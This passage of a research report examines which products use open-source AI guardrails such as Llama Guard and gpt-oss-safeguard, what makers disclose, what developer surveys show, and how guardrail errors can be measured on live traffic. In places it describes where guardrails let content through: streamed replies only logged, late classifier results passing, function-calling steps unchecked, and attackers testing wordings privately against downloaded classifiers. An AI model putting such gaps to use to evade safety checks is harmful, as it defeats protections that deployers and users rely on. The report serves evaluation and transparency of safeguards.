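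Even this arrangement leaves gaps in what outsiders can see. ROOST's free tool Coop connects to OpenAI's classifier and handles what happens after content is flagged, including human review, appeals and reports to NCMEC. Organisations run Coop on their own servers, so OpenAI can see that its classifier gave an image a high score but doesn't automatically learn that a reviewer disagreed or that a user won an appeal. NCMEC receives the reports that organisations decide to send, which exclude the false alarms that reviewers dismissed.

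Requiring approval suits a tool for detecting illegal images, where careless handling could do serious harm, but it would be a heavy burden on a student who wants to try a prompt-attack detector. It would also remove much of the independence that makes open weights attractive.

### What developers disclose about use

Developers publish little about what happens after they release a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. The average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Usage data and the effects of models after release were among the least disclosed topics.

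The drop in the average partly reflects new indicators and a different set of companies. But Meta's score fell by 29 points, about half its total, and OpenAI's fell by 14. Among the six companies the index has covered in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI, which both publish guardrails, had the highest scores in 2023 and now have the lowest. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, three influential developers of open models, averaged 30.

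Companies that release their models openly can still be transparent. IBM, which also releases its flagship model openly, scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* cautions that publishing weights does not guarantee transparency about downstream use.

The index measures what companies disclose, not what they know. A low score could mean that Meta has a detailed breakdown of Llama users from its forms but hasn't published it, or that it has little idea how many of those users put the model into a product. Wan and colleagues also assessed flagship models rather than guardrails, so Meta could in principle improve its score considerably without releasing any figures about Llama Guard.

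Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has looked more directly at what companies do after they release a model. It reviewed more than 150 documents to examine how well 13 providers share usage information and report incidents, among other practices, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). This review also concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Neither project counts the guardrails in use.

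### Should guardrails report more?

Having guardrails send more data to their makers would put users' privacy at risk, because the messages that a guardrail flags are often the most private ones in a product. A pupil might tell the homework assistant about abuse at home or thoughts of suicide, and sending that text to Meta to check a classifier's accuracy would be a serious breach of trust. Removing names would not always help, since the story itself can identify the pupil.

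Most of the usage data discussed above is much less sensitive. NeMo's reports describe settings, and vLLM's describe hardware. A maker can also limit what it receives. Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection* explains that TRL, a library for training language models, reports well-known model designs by name and replaces private ones with "other". OneTrust's *Observability & Metrics* describes a commercial guardrail that sends only aggregated results to the company's cloud service, without prompts or responses. Totals can still identify people when groups are small. If only one pupil at a school uses the assistant in the evening, a report of one self-harm flag at 9 p.m. is not anonymous. Combining figures across many schools and longer periods would reduce that risk.

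Software at air-gapped sites, which have no internet connection, cannot report its use automatically. Red Hat's *Telemetry data collection* advises administrators that they can turn off reporting at such sites, because failed attempts to connect could slow the software down. That advice concerns a tool for developers, but a guardrail on an isolated network would have the same problem. An administrator could send a monthly summary by hand, but many would probably not bother, and some military or industrial sites would not be allowed to.

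Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. The number of messages a guardrail checks roughly indicates how many customers a product has. NeMo's list of active features includes services from security companies such as CrowdStrike and Trend Micro, so a report can reveal a deployer's suppliers. Security teams also worry that an attacker who knows a product uses Prompt Guard can download the same model and try thousands of wordings in private until one gets through. A public list of companies and their guardrails would make this easier. Aggregate figures, such as the share of NeMo installations that use Llama Guard, would help an attacker much less because they don't identify a target. Secrecy offers limited protection, since an attacker can test a prompt against all the popular open guardrails before trying it on a product.

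Aggregating reports therefore addresses much of the security objection, but it also hides which products use which guardrail. If reporting is voluntary, the results could also make guardrail use look much better than it is, because careful companies may well be more willing to report. Suppose 1,000 companies use a guardrail and 200 of them let it block messages. If half of those 200 send reports but only 5% of the other 800 do, the maker will hear from 140 companies. Of these, 100 (71%) will have blocking switched on, compared with 20% of all the companies using the guardrail.

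Reporting only counts keeps messages private, but a count of blocked messages doesn't show how many were unsafe. The homework company could have its own staff review a random sample of flagged and unflagged messages. It could then publish how many in each group were unsafe, the policy the reviewers applied, and the share of all traffic that the guardrail flagged. No pupil's messages would have to leave the company. Outsiders would have to trust the reviewers or pay an auditor to check their work. The company would have to have staff read the messages and then publish its guardrail's mistakes, which few companies will do unless a customer or regulator asks.

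## Which deployed products are known to use open-source guardrails?

The best-documented users of open-source guardrails are companies that sell AI infrastructure to other companies. Cloudflare, Snowflake and Databricks have each built a version of Llama Guard into a service and named the version publicly. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has put gpt-oss-safeguard on its production servers. Documentation this specific is hard to find for consumer products such as chat assistants.

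The best evidence of a deployment is usually the deployer's own technical documentation, because paying customers build on it and would notice mistakes. It also often states which version of the guardrail the product uses and where. A case study names a user, but the tool's maker often writes it to attract more users. Claims by a maker or host that unnamed customers run a tool "in production" are hard for anyone else to check. A logo on a website is even weaker evidence, since it may represent a donation or partnership rather than use of the software.

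### Cloudflare's AI Gateway

Cloudflare's AI Gateway has offered guardrails since February 2025, according to *Introducing Guardrails in AI Gateway* (2025). The August 2026 version of Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* names two classifiers. Llama Guard 3 8B covers thirteen of its fourteen categories, all except the abuse of code-running tools, and Prompt Guard 2 86M checks for prompt injection. Both run on Cloudflare's own machines.

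If the homework company sent its messages through AI Gateway, an engineer would have to turn guardrails on and then set each category to "ignore", "flag" or "block", separately for prompts and replies. Llama Guard's categories alone would require 26 choices. The gateway logs a flagged prompt but still sends it to the main model. In Liao's example of blocking, from *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, a user asks how to steal company data without being detected, Llama Guard assigns the prompt to non-violent crimes, and the gateway returns an error without sending the prompt to OpenAI's model.

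The settings also determine what happens when the classifier returns no result, as in an outage. If the engineer has set at least one category to "block", the gateway rejects the request and the user sees an error. If she has only set categories to "flag", the request continues unchecked.

A Cloudflare customer that sets every category to "block" may block violations in prompts but only log them in replies. This can happen when a chat product streams its replies, as many do, showing the words as the model produces them. On one of Cloudflare's two interfaces, the gateway checks a streamed reply and logs the verdict, but the user receives the whole reply regardless. On the other, the gateway holds the reply until the check is finished and then delivers it in one piece.

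Cloudflare's documentation is good evidence that the company has integrated Llama Guard into a service that can block messages. Neither the documentation nor Liao's launch post gives the number of customers who have turned guardrails on, or the number who use them to block messages. Some customers may have decided against turning them on because Llama Guard typically adds about half a second to each request. Cloudflare runs the classifier and presumably stores each customer's settings, so it could probably count both groups without reading any messages.

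### Other services with Llama Guard built in

Cloudflare also uses Llama Guard 3 in Firewall for AI, which checks prompts before they reach a customer's AI application. *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* (Radwan and Deschamps) describes a beta version from August 2025. Customers write their own rules, for example to log sexual content or to block every prompt that Llama Guard classifies as unsafe. The firewall allows each analysis two seconds, then uses whichever results are ready. If Llama Guard's result is late, a rule that depends on it presumably doesn't apply and the prompt goes through. In the same situation, AI Gateway refuses the request if the customer has chosen to block. Knowing that a product uses Llama Guard 3 is therefore not enough to tell how it handles a late result, even when the same company built both products.

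Snowflake, which sells a cloud platform for storing and analysing data, made Cortex Guard generally available in July 2024 (Snowflake, 2024). At launch, the feature used Llama Guard 2 to check a model's replies before they reached the customer's application. It was off unless the developer added "guardrails: true" to a request. When enabled, it replaced an unsafe reply with "Response filtered by Cortex Guard". According to a later version of Snowflake's documentation, the classifier is Llama Guard 3.

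Like its competitor Snowflake, Databricks chose Llama Guard 2. Databricks' *Governance for model serving endpoints (legacy)* describes the classifier as an optional safety filter for requests and replies. Once a customer turns it on, the filter blocks unsafe messages and returns a default message. During function calling, in which a model asks other software to do something, the filter checks only the final reply and skips the intermediate steps.

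In an early blog post, the hosting company OctoAI (2024) wrote that its customers were using Llama Guard in production to detect unsafe prompts, but it did not name any of them. The company was also setting up its own system to run the classifier on a sample of logged traffic and warn customers about accounts that broke the rules. Such a system can lead to action against an account, but it cannot stop the original message.

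### Tools that a company merely offers

Cloud companies also list guardrails in catalogues of models that customers can run. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* describes the classifier as ready for commercial use and gives the terms of a trial service. Microsoft's catalogue includes Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. These listings don't show whether any customer runs the models, or whether NVIDIA or Microsoft relies on them in its own products.

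When a customer uses certain hosted models from Microsoft's catalogue, Microsoft by default applies filters from Azure AI Content Safety, its own closed service. The catalogue also lists Llama Guard, but that listing is not evidence that Microsoft uses it to guard those models.

Publishing a guardrail also doesn't show that a company uses it in its own products. In *ROOST in Review*, François (2025) credits IBM with contributing open-source guardrails and Roblox with publishing safety models for voice and language-model applications. She does not state which of the companies' own products run these tools.

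### What Meta and OpenAI disclose about their own use

Meta reports that it uses LlamaFirewall, an open-source toolkit for protecting AI agents, in its own production systems. The toolkit combines Prompt Guard 2 with a check on the agent's reasoning and a scanner for insecure code. Meta's report of production use doesn't name a product or specify which checks can stop an agent. For Llama Guard 4, Meta announced only that developers could use it through the Llama API, then in limited preview. This doesn't show whether Meta's own chat assistant uses the classifier.

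OpenAI's disclosures support only the claim that it runs a model related to gpt-oss-safeguard in production, not that it runs gpt-oss-safeguard itself. OpenAI uses an internal tool called Safety Reasoner in production and describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight implementation of the same approach. ROOST, OpenAI's partner in the release, less carefully introduced the open model as one already in use in "some of the most consequential products for safety", which could lead readers to conclude that ChatGPT runs it.

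Later announcements have added little about who uses the open model. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. It credits outside advisers, including Common Sense Media, but names no product that has adopted the policies. François mentions a hackathon for people who wanted to test the model.

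### Wikimedia's trial of gpt-oss-safeguard

*Explore gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, an entry on Wikimedia's public work tracker, Phabricator, is the most specific public record of anyone deploying gpt-oss-safeguard. Wikimedia's engineers began testing the model in February 2026 as a way to reduce the burden on volunteer moderators by filtering and tagging content. They also noticed that OpenAI's published tests had not directly measured how well the model applies a supplied policy in different languages, so Wikimedia might have to run its own tests with real Wikipedia policies, one language at a time.

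A second task, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on LiftWing*, describes deploying the model on Lift Wing, the system that serves Wikimedia's machine-learning models. The engineers spent much of their effort on speed. On one graphics processor, the model had a median response time of 4 seconds and handled about 13.6 requests per second. With two processors and a faster connection between them, the median fell to 2.8 seconds and the model handled about 16.5 requests per second. The engineers then put it on the production servers at the request of the internal team that wanted to use it. Their example request was obvious spam about winning $10,000, which the model correctly labelled a violation.

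"Production" here describes the servers, where the model was running and other Wikimedia software could send it text and a policy and receive a verdict. That goes further than a download, but the task does not show that the model was integrated into a working moderation tool, checked any live Wikipedia edit, or led to any removal. The intended use also differs from that of the chat assistants discussed so far, because the model would judge what people write on Wikipedia instead of guarding another AI system.

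Wikimedia soon tried CoPE-B-A4B, another open model that judges text against a supplied policy. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy CoPE-B-A4B on LiftWing* records that engineers deployed it first in a test area and then in production. By June 2026, it was handling about 32 requests per second in load tests, with a median response time of about 36 milliseconds. The gap between it and gpt-oss-safeguard is large, at almost eighty times, though the exact ratio means little because the two models' tests may have used different prompts. CoPE-B returns only a label and probabilities, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning first.

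During this work, the engineers removed gpt-oss-safeguard from the test area. The task records no decision about the production copy. Anyone who read only the earlier task would list Wikimedia as a user of gpt-oss-safeguard and might not know that its engineers had moved to another model.

### Osprey, a tool with named users and published volumes

Osprey shows how much more a maker can disclose. The chat platform Discord developed it and released it as open source with ROOST in 2025. It is a rules engine, not a safety classifier, and applies conditions written by people. The social network Bluesky uses one rule against T-shirt sellers. If a new account comes from a country on a high-risk list and uses a known spam domain, Osprey labels the account a spammer without needing a model to judge what the post means.

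Chang, in *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*, reports that Osprey processes over 45 million events a day at Bluesky and triggers over 100,000 enforcement actions. According to ROOST (2026), which dates the case study to February, Osprey reads the network's stream of events, applies the rules, and sends its decisions to a receiver on Bluesky's servers, which acts in the company's moderation console. This covers all four stages of adoption.

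The figures work out to about one action per 450 events. That ratio doesn't measure how much abuse there is on Bluesky, because many events are routine and one account may trigger several actions. It also doesn't show how many of the actions were correct. ROOST wrote the case study to promote its own tool, which may have influenced its choice of enthusiastic quotations from Bluesky's staff. But Bluesky allowed ROOST to publish specific numbers and could contradict them if they were wrong.

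Other sources support parts of the account. Miller and Ayu, writing for Discord in *Osprey*, call the software "our safety rules engine", which is direct evidence from a second user. Blaede and Bertucio, in *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, add that Discord processes "orders of magnitude" more events than Bluesky and that Matrix, an open messaging network, also uses the tool. When ROOST released version 1.0, it put the daily volume at over 50 million events in "production environments like Bluesky", but did not make clear whether that figure covered one platform or several. Discord has also written that more than 360 million users are part of an "ecosystem" in which open-source safety tools are in use. That number describes the reach of whole platforms and does not show how many of them use Osprey or how many people its rules have affected.

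ROOST's home page, *Safety for Everyone*, lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey, but it lists no users for the ROOST Model Community, the project through which ROOST supports the classifier gpt-oss-safeguard. The page also shows the logos of partners such as Zoom, Roblox and Wikimedia without connecting them to particular tools, so a reader wouldn't learn from it about the trial that Wikimedia's engineers described in detail.

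One possible reason for the difference is that Osprey's users risk less by being named. Attackers can download a public classifier and test attacks against it, but they can't work out Bluesky's private rules from Osprey's public code. Osprey also started inside a large company, so it had a prominent user before ROOST released it.

### The deployments side by side

The table lists the strongest type of evidence first. "Integrated" refers to the company that built the tool into its service, and its customers may have made different choices. Each date is when the evidence appeared or the period it covers, so a deployment may have ended since.

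| Date | Deployment | Tool and version | What it checks | Evidence | Stage shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 to August 2026 | Cloudflare AI Gateway | Llama Guard 3 8B; Prompt Guard 2 86M by August 2026 | Prompts and replies | Deployer's documentation | Integrated; customers choose whether to block |
| August 2025 | Cloudflare Firewall for AI | Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | Deployer's technical post | Integrated, in beta; customers write the rules |
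| From July 2024 | Snowflake Cortex Guard | Llama Guard 2, later 3 | Replies | Deployer's documentation | Integrated; blocks if a customer turns it on |
| Undated, now "legacy" | Databricks AI Gateway | Llama Guard 2 8B | Prompts and replies | Deployer's documentation | Integrated, in preview; blocks if a customer turns it on |
| First half of 2026 | Wikimedia Lift Wing | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Text sent by internal tools | Deployer's engineering records | Running in production; use on live edits not shown |
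| Mid-2026 | Wikimedia Lift Wing | CoPE-B-A4B | Text sent by internal tools | Deployer's engineering records | Running in production; use on live edits not shown |
| February 2026 | Bluesky | Osprey (a rules engine) | Events on the network | Named case study | Enforcing |
| 2025 | Unnamed systems at Meta | LlamaFirewall | AI agents | Maker's statement | Switched on; enforcement not shown |
| February 2024 | Unnamed OctoAI customers | Llama Guard | Prompts and chat traffic | Host's statement | Switched on; enforcement not shown |
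| Undated | Zoom and other ROOST partners | None specified | Not stated | Logo | None |

Osprey is the only tool in the table shown to be used for enforcement at a named company, and it is not a classifier. For Llama Guard, the evidence is strongest on what service providers have built, but it does not show what their customers have done with it.

### Could "Built with Llama" reveal more?

A researcher could, in principle, find unannounced deployments by searching the web for the "Built with Llama" notice that Meta's licence requires. The services in the table allow a small test of this method, because they are already known to use Llama Guard.

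A search for the exact phrase "Built with Llama" would find Cloudflare's Firewall for AI, because Radwan and Deschamps use those words to describe the new feature. It would miss the launch post for AI Gateway, in which Liao writes that Llama Guard "powered" the feature, although Cloudflare may display the phrase elsewhere. It would also miss Databricks, which writes that its filter is "built with Meta Llama 3", and Snowflake, which writes that Cortex Guard is "built with Meta's Llama Guard 3". A researcher would therefore need to search for several variants.

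The search would also return false leads. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for Llama Guard 4 includes "Built with Llama" in its licensing terms, even though NVIDIA only offers the model to developers. Products that use Llama only as their main model would probably add many more false leads, so the researcher would have to read each page for a mention of Llama Guard or Prompt Guard.

The clause is least effective for the products that matter most to the public. If the homework company used Llama Guard through Cloudflare's AI Gateway, it would not handle the model's weights and might reasonably assume that Cloudflare was responsible for the notice. Its pupils would then see no mention of Llama. The clause also doesn't cover guardrails from other developers, such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

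Refusal messages may be a better clue in a few cases. A user who sees "Response filtered by Cortex Guard" has evidence that Snowflake's guardrail is on and blocking. AI Gateway's message, "Prompt blocked due to security configurations", is more generic. A researcher could search public complaints and screenshots for both messages, but would find only some of the deployments, because developers can easily replace the messages with their own.

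### Who is missing from the list

The table consists mostly of infrastructure companies, which have a practical reason to publish details of their guardrails. Their customers are developers who need to know which languages a classifier supports, how much delay it adds and what its category codes mean. A company that runs a companion app has less reason to tell users which classifier screens their messages, and it may worry that doing so would help attackers. The table is therefore only weak evidence that few consumer products use open-source guardrails. Many could be using Llama Guard through Cloudflare without either company announcing it.

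Withdrawals are even harder to see than deployments. An older copy of Snowflake's page on its AI functions described Cortex Guard, but a newer copy does not mention it. Snowflake may have retired the feature or may only have reorganised its documentation. Cortex Guard is also easily confused with a newer product, Cortex AI Guardrails. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Guardrails (General availability)* (2026) announces protection against prompt injection and jailbreaks, but Snowflake's *Cortex AI Guardrails* does not identify the underlying model. The newer product's "block" mode only warns the main model about suspicious content so that it can ignore the hidden instructions.

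Databricks has made a similar change and now recommends a newer gateway. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes guardrails that use a language model to judge messages against a template or the customer's own prompt. Customers who move to the new gateway may stop using Llama Guard without noticing, while the old documentation page still names it.

An accurate list would therefore need regular checks and saved copies of each page. Cloudflare says it may change the model behind AI Gateway and will update its documentation if it does. Saving that page every month would give a fairly good record of which classifier Cloudflare offered, but wouldn't show which customers had set it to block.

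## What do surveys of developers and companies say?

None of the surveys from late 2024 to 2026 gives the share of deployed products in which an open-source guardrail can block a message. They measure how much companies worry about AI risks, whether companies try to reduce those risks, and how they monitor their systems. A survey could include a direct question to deployers about whether their guardrails can block messages, but few come close to this.

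### The AI Alliance's survey of its members

The most relevant survey is by the AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and other organisations that supports open-source AI. *The State of Open Source AI Trust and Safety*, by Spisak, Greco and colleagues, reports on 110 responses from Alliance members. The AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety* labels the results the "End of 2024 Edition", so they predate both Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard. Meta and IBM, which both publish guardrails, led the group that ran the survey.

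Respondents rated safety at about 8 out of 10 as a concern for their applications. When asked what was missing, they most often chose better safety evaluations, followed by automated red-teaming (using software to attack a model and find its weaknesses) and better guardrails. The request for better guardrails is hard to interpret because it could come from companies whose classifier keeps refusing harmless questions or from companies that have found nothing worth installing.

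The survey also asked which safety tools members used. Besides the tools listed in the survey, members wrote in Granite Guardian (IBM's family of open-source safety classifiers), Citadel Lens, LibrAI and "homegrown internal tools". At least one respondent therefore reported using an unlisted open-source classifier, but respondents who named a tool may have it in a product or may only have tested it. Spisak and colleagues also describe ten open-source guardrail projects, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which they chose by looking across the field rather than from survey responses.

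Suppose half of the 110 respondents had said they used an open-source guardrail. If the respondents were a random sample from a large population, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 110), or about 9 percentage points, so the true share would plausibly lie between 41% and 59%.

However, members of an open-source association are not a random sample of companies. If 50% of members used an open-source guardrail but only 5% of all companies did, the survey result would be about 50%. Surveying 11,000 similar organisations would cut the margin of error to under one percentage point, but the estimate would still be about ten times the true figure.

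The responses may not even represent the Alliance well. Enterprises made up 19% of its roughly 140 members, or about 27 organisations, but supplied about 55 of the 110 responses. Unless many respondents classified their employers differently from the Alliance, some enterprises must have responded more than once. Colleagues at one company will often describe the same systems, so the 110 responses contain less information than responses from 110 separate companies would.

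### Companies' reports of reducing risk

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a larger survey, run with the consulting firm McKinsey. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organisations answered between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or investment. None of the responses came from China.

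Respondents said which risks they considered relevant to their organisation and which they were actively mitigating:

| Risk | Relevant | Actively mitigated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% |

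These figures don't show how many companies use guardrails. A company can mitigate inaccuracy by having staff check every answer, and Llama Guard 3's fourteen categories don't include ordinary factual mistakes. The gap for unintended actions is more relevant to guardrail use, since prompt-attack detectors are meant to prevent some of them, but companies can also reduce that risk by limiting what an AI agent is allowed to do.

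In the same survey, 36% of respondents cited gaps in "RAI tooling and control" (RAI is responsible AI) as a main obstacle to fully using AI agents. Some may have wanted better guardrails, and others better logs or approval systems.

In the same survey, 25% of respondents said that responsible-AI policies had reduced incidents, but only 8% of organisations reported having had any AI incidents, the same share as a year earlier. These results are hard to reconcile. Some respondents may have counted minor mishaps in one answer and only serious harm in the other. Whatever the explanation, the 25% figure is weak evidence that safety measures work.

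Stanford HAI presents the average maturity score of 2.3 out of 4 as a 2025 result, while McKinsey presents the same score as a 2026 result, so anyone collecting such surveys could easily count this one twice.

### The survey with a published questionnaire

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a study of people who build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often using other software. Researchers at Berkeley, IBM and other institutions collected 306 survey responses between July and October 2025 and focused on the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed 20 teams. They published all 47 survey questions, none of which asks about guardrails or safety classifiers, although their literature review includes Meta's LlamaFirewall.

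The closest question was which methods "give you confidence your agentic/assistant system is consistently producing high quality outputs". The options included expert review, rules written for a particular field, and "LLM-as-a-Judge", in which a language model assesses the output. Of the 31 respondents with deployed systems who answered, 74% relied on human checks and 52% on a language model as judge. A team running Llama Guard might have chosen the judge option, "Other", or nothing, because it didn't think of blocking harmful requests as a matter of quality. With 31 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

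Some of the interviewed teams might do without a guardrail partly because they restrict their agents in other ways. Six teams let their agents read information but not change anything, and three ran them in isolated or simulated environments. Another team limited its agent to each user's own access rights. Measures like these can prevent an agent from deleting a database, but they don't stop it from giving a user dangerous advice. The study's findings may therefore not apply well to public chat assistants, especially since 52% of the deployed systems in the survey mainly served an organisation's own employees.

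The study also shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Of the survey respondents with deployed systems, 61% used an outside framework to build their agent, compared with three of the 20 interviewed teams (15%). Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents through an online course, events and professional networks, but began the interviews with large technology companies they already knew. They acknowledge these biases and warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

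### Surveys by companies that sell AI tools

Software vendors have run larger surveys, but they tend to ask about the problems their own products address. LangChain, which sells a service for observing and evaluating agents, collected 1,340 responses in November and December 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering* report. The survey found that 89% of respondents had some form of observability (a way to see what their agents were doing) and 52% ran evaluations on test sets. The report does not discuss guardrails.

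In the same survey, 45% of respondents with agents in production ran "online evals", which assess an agent's behaviour in real use. These teams may already have the tools to check a guardrail's decisions on live traffic, though they could equally be using them only to score how helpful the agent's answers are.

Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) gives a figure for satisfaction with guardrails, but is inconsistent about what the figure measures. Cleanlab, another vendor, received 1,837 responses in August 2025 and analysed the 95 from people with agents in production. The summary says that fewer than one in three teams are satisfied with "observability and guardrail solutions", while the detailed section reports the same low satisfaction with "observability and evaluations". Respondents may have rated their testing tools, in which case the summary misreports their answers as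 being about guardrails.

In mid-2025, Lakera, which sells guardrails, surveyed people working on AI development, deployment or security. Its *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) cautions that the results are unweighted, meaning that Lakera did not adjust them to match the wider industry, and that the margins of error are "non-trivial". The report is more candid than most vendor reports, but Lakera still has an interest in finding that customers are unprepared for AI attacks.

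Other surveys cover respondents' worries or wishes. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, found in May 2026 that 44% of respondents strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier to using agents at work, down from 56% the year before. Better guardrails could have contributed to the fall, but so could better models or greater familiarity with agents. Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) asked, "What guardrails do you need to establish trust?" The answers describe what respondents want from AI in monitoring software, and they may not have any of it yet.

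People can recommend safeguards far more often than they use them. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security practitioners, compared the safeguards that participants recommended for language models with those they had deployed. Nearly all of them recommended retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies a model with relevant documents before it answers, but only one reported using it. Participants also proposed fine-tuning, but none had done it. Some recommended running models on an organisation's own machines to prevent data leaks, but relied on commercial cloud models themselves. None of these measures is a guardrail in the sense used here, but surveys that ask only which guardrails people favour may well overstate use in the same way.

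### How the wording changes the answer

The word "guardrail" is too broad for a yes-or-no question. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* lists "implementing guardrails to limit model behavior" among the ways organisations manage the risks of open-source AI tools. A company could do that with a self-hosted classifier, a cloud provider's filter or a few sentences in its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives its main model. Pan and colleagues, who use the word for text in prompts, found that system prompts often grow very long as teams add guardrails, exceptions and policies. Of the deployed agents for which they had figures, 12% used prompts of more than 10,000 tokens.

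The homework company's survey answers would depend heavily on the question. Suppose its system prompt has always told the assistant to stick to schoolwork. As before, the company is only testing Llama Guard in January, has it configured but inactive in April, and is logging its verdicts by late June.

| Question | January | April | Late June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have guardrails? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
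| Do you use Llama Guard? | Perhaps | Probably yes | Yes |
| Did Llama Guard check any pupils' messages in the past week? | No | No | Yes |
| Can Llama Guard stop a message? | No | No | No |

A survey that asked only the first question would record the company as protected all along, even though Llama Guard never stopped a message.

Surveys can also undercount use. A company that gets Llama Guard through Cloudflare's gateway might honestly answer that it doesn't use the model, and one with a cloud provider's default filter might not know that the filter is on. Answers also depend on who responds. A head of risk may know that company policy requires a guardrail but not that an engineer left its list of checks empty. The engineer may know the settings of only one product.

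### Questions that would separate the stages

A better survey would ask each respondent to choose one live product and check its settings before answering. Pan and colleagues already asked people to describe a single system. The questions below would separate the stages of adoption, with another question about performance. Each should allow "don't know" as an answer.

1. Which of these guardrails, and which versions, has your team downloaded or gained access to? The list should name specific tools, such as Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with space for others.
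2. Which of them are in this product's current code or settings, either directly or through an outside service?
3. In the past seven days, which of them checked real users' messages, the model's replies, or both, and roughly what share of each?
4. When each one flags something, does the product stop it, change it, send it to a person, or log it and let it through? Please answer separately for users' messages and the model's replies.
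5. In the past three months, has anyone reviewed a random sample of both flagged and unflagged items to see how often the guardrail was wrong? If so, how many items did they review, and what did they find?

The results should give every share as a percentage of all the products surveyed. Suppose the survey covers 400 products, 80 of them have a named guardrail switched on, and 30 of those let it block messages. It would be true that 38% of the products using the guardrail have blocking enabled, but a reader who wants to know how common this protection is needs the share of all products, which is 7.5%.

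## How can a guardrail's errors be measured on live traffic?

A guardrail's log records which messages it flagged, but not which verdicts were wrong. To find the errors, a company needs people to check the messages themselves, and it can usually afford to have only a tiny share checked. What it learns about the errors depends heavily on how it chooses those messages.

Suppose the homework company has grown and now receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 0.5% are unsafe. Its guardrail has a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 9% (the next section gives the source of these two rates). An average day then looks like this:

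| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly unsafe | 4,250 | 750 | 5,000 |
| Truly safe | 89,550 | 905,450 | 995,000 |
| Total | 93,800 | 906,200 | 1,000,000 |

The company itself sees only the bottom row and has to estimate the rest.

### The effect of prevalence

Only about 4.5% of the flags are correct (4,250 of 93,800), which means about 21 false alarms for every unsafe message caught. That may seem odd for a classifier that is right about 91% of safe messages, but safe messages outnumber unsafe ones by 199 to 1. The general formula is:

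precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The same guardrail, with the same recall and false positive rate, would have very different precision in other products:

| Prevalence | Unsafe messages flagged | Safe messages flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 425,000 | 45,000 | 90.4% |
| 10% | 85,000 | 81,000 | 51.2% |
| 0.5% | 4,250 | 89,550 | 4.5% |
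| 0.1% | 850 | 89,910 | 0.9% |

The top row resembles a laboratory test such as Meta's for Llama Guard 3, in which nearly half the items were unsafe. A developer could accurately report that a guardrail had 90% precision on such a test, even though more than 19 out of 20 of its flags would be wrong at the homework company.

Even if the guardrail caught all 5,000 unsafe messages, its precision would rise only to 5.3%. To make half its flags correct, the company would have to cut the false positive rate from 9% to about 0.43%.

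Precision can also change while the classifier stays the same. If half as many pupils sent unsafe messages during the exams, precision would fall to about 2.3%. A company that tracked only precision might conclude that its guardrail had got worse.

### What the flagged messages leave out

Reviewing flagged messages is the easiest check, because the guardrail has already collected them. If reviewers read 1,000 flagged messages chosen at random, they should find about 45 unsafe ones. The 95% margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the company could estimate that precision is between roughly 3% and 6%, and that the guardrail catches between about 3,000 and 5,500 unsafe messages a day.

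This sample contains no information about misses. If the guardrail missed 4,250 unsafe messages a day instead of 750, its recall would be 50% instead of 85%, but the flagged messages would look the same. The company can detect the difference only by reviewing passed messages, of which about one in 1,208 is a miss.

Now suppose reviewers read 2,000 passed messages, also chosen at random. They should expect fewer than two misses (1.66 on average), and about one audit in five will find none at all. The company can't conclude from a clean audit that its guardrail catches everything. The usual upper limit is the miss rate, u, at which a clean audit would still happen 5% of the time:

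(1 − u)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so u ≈ 0.15%

At that rate the guardrail would miss about 1,360 messages a day. Even if the company knew that the guardrail caught 4,250, recall could be as low as 76%. This calculation uses the simplest case of the exact binomial limit. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same limit to work out how many labels a company needs before it can certify an automated decision system.

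Their results also show that separate guarantees for different groups, such as languages or types of harm, require more reviewed decisions per group. If a system's decisions are wrong 5% of the time, a company that wants to certify that the true figure is below 10% needs 179 reviewed decisions for an 80% chance of succeeding with a single group. With fifty groups, it needs 450 for each. If the true error rate is 9%, closer to the limit, the requirement for each of the fifty groups rises to 13,407.

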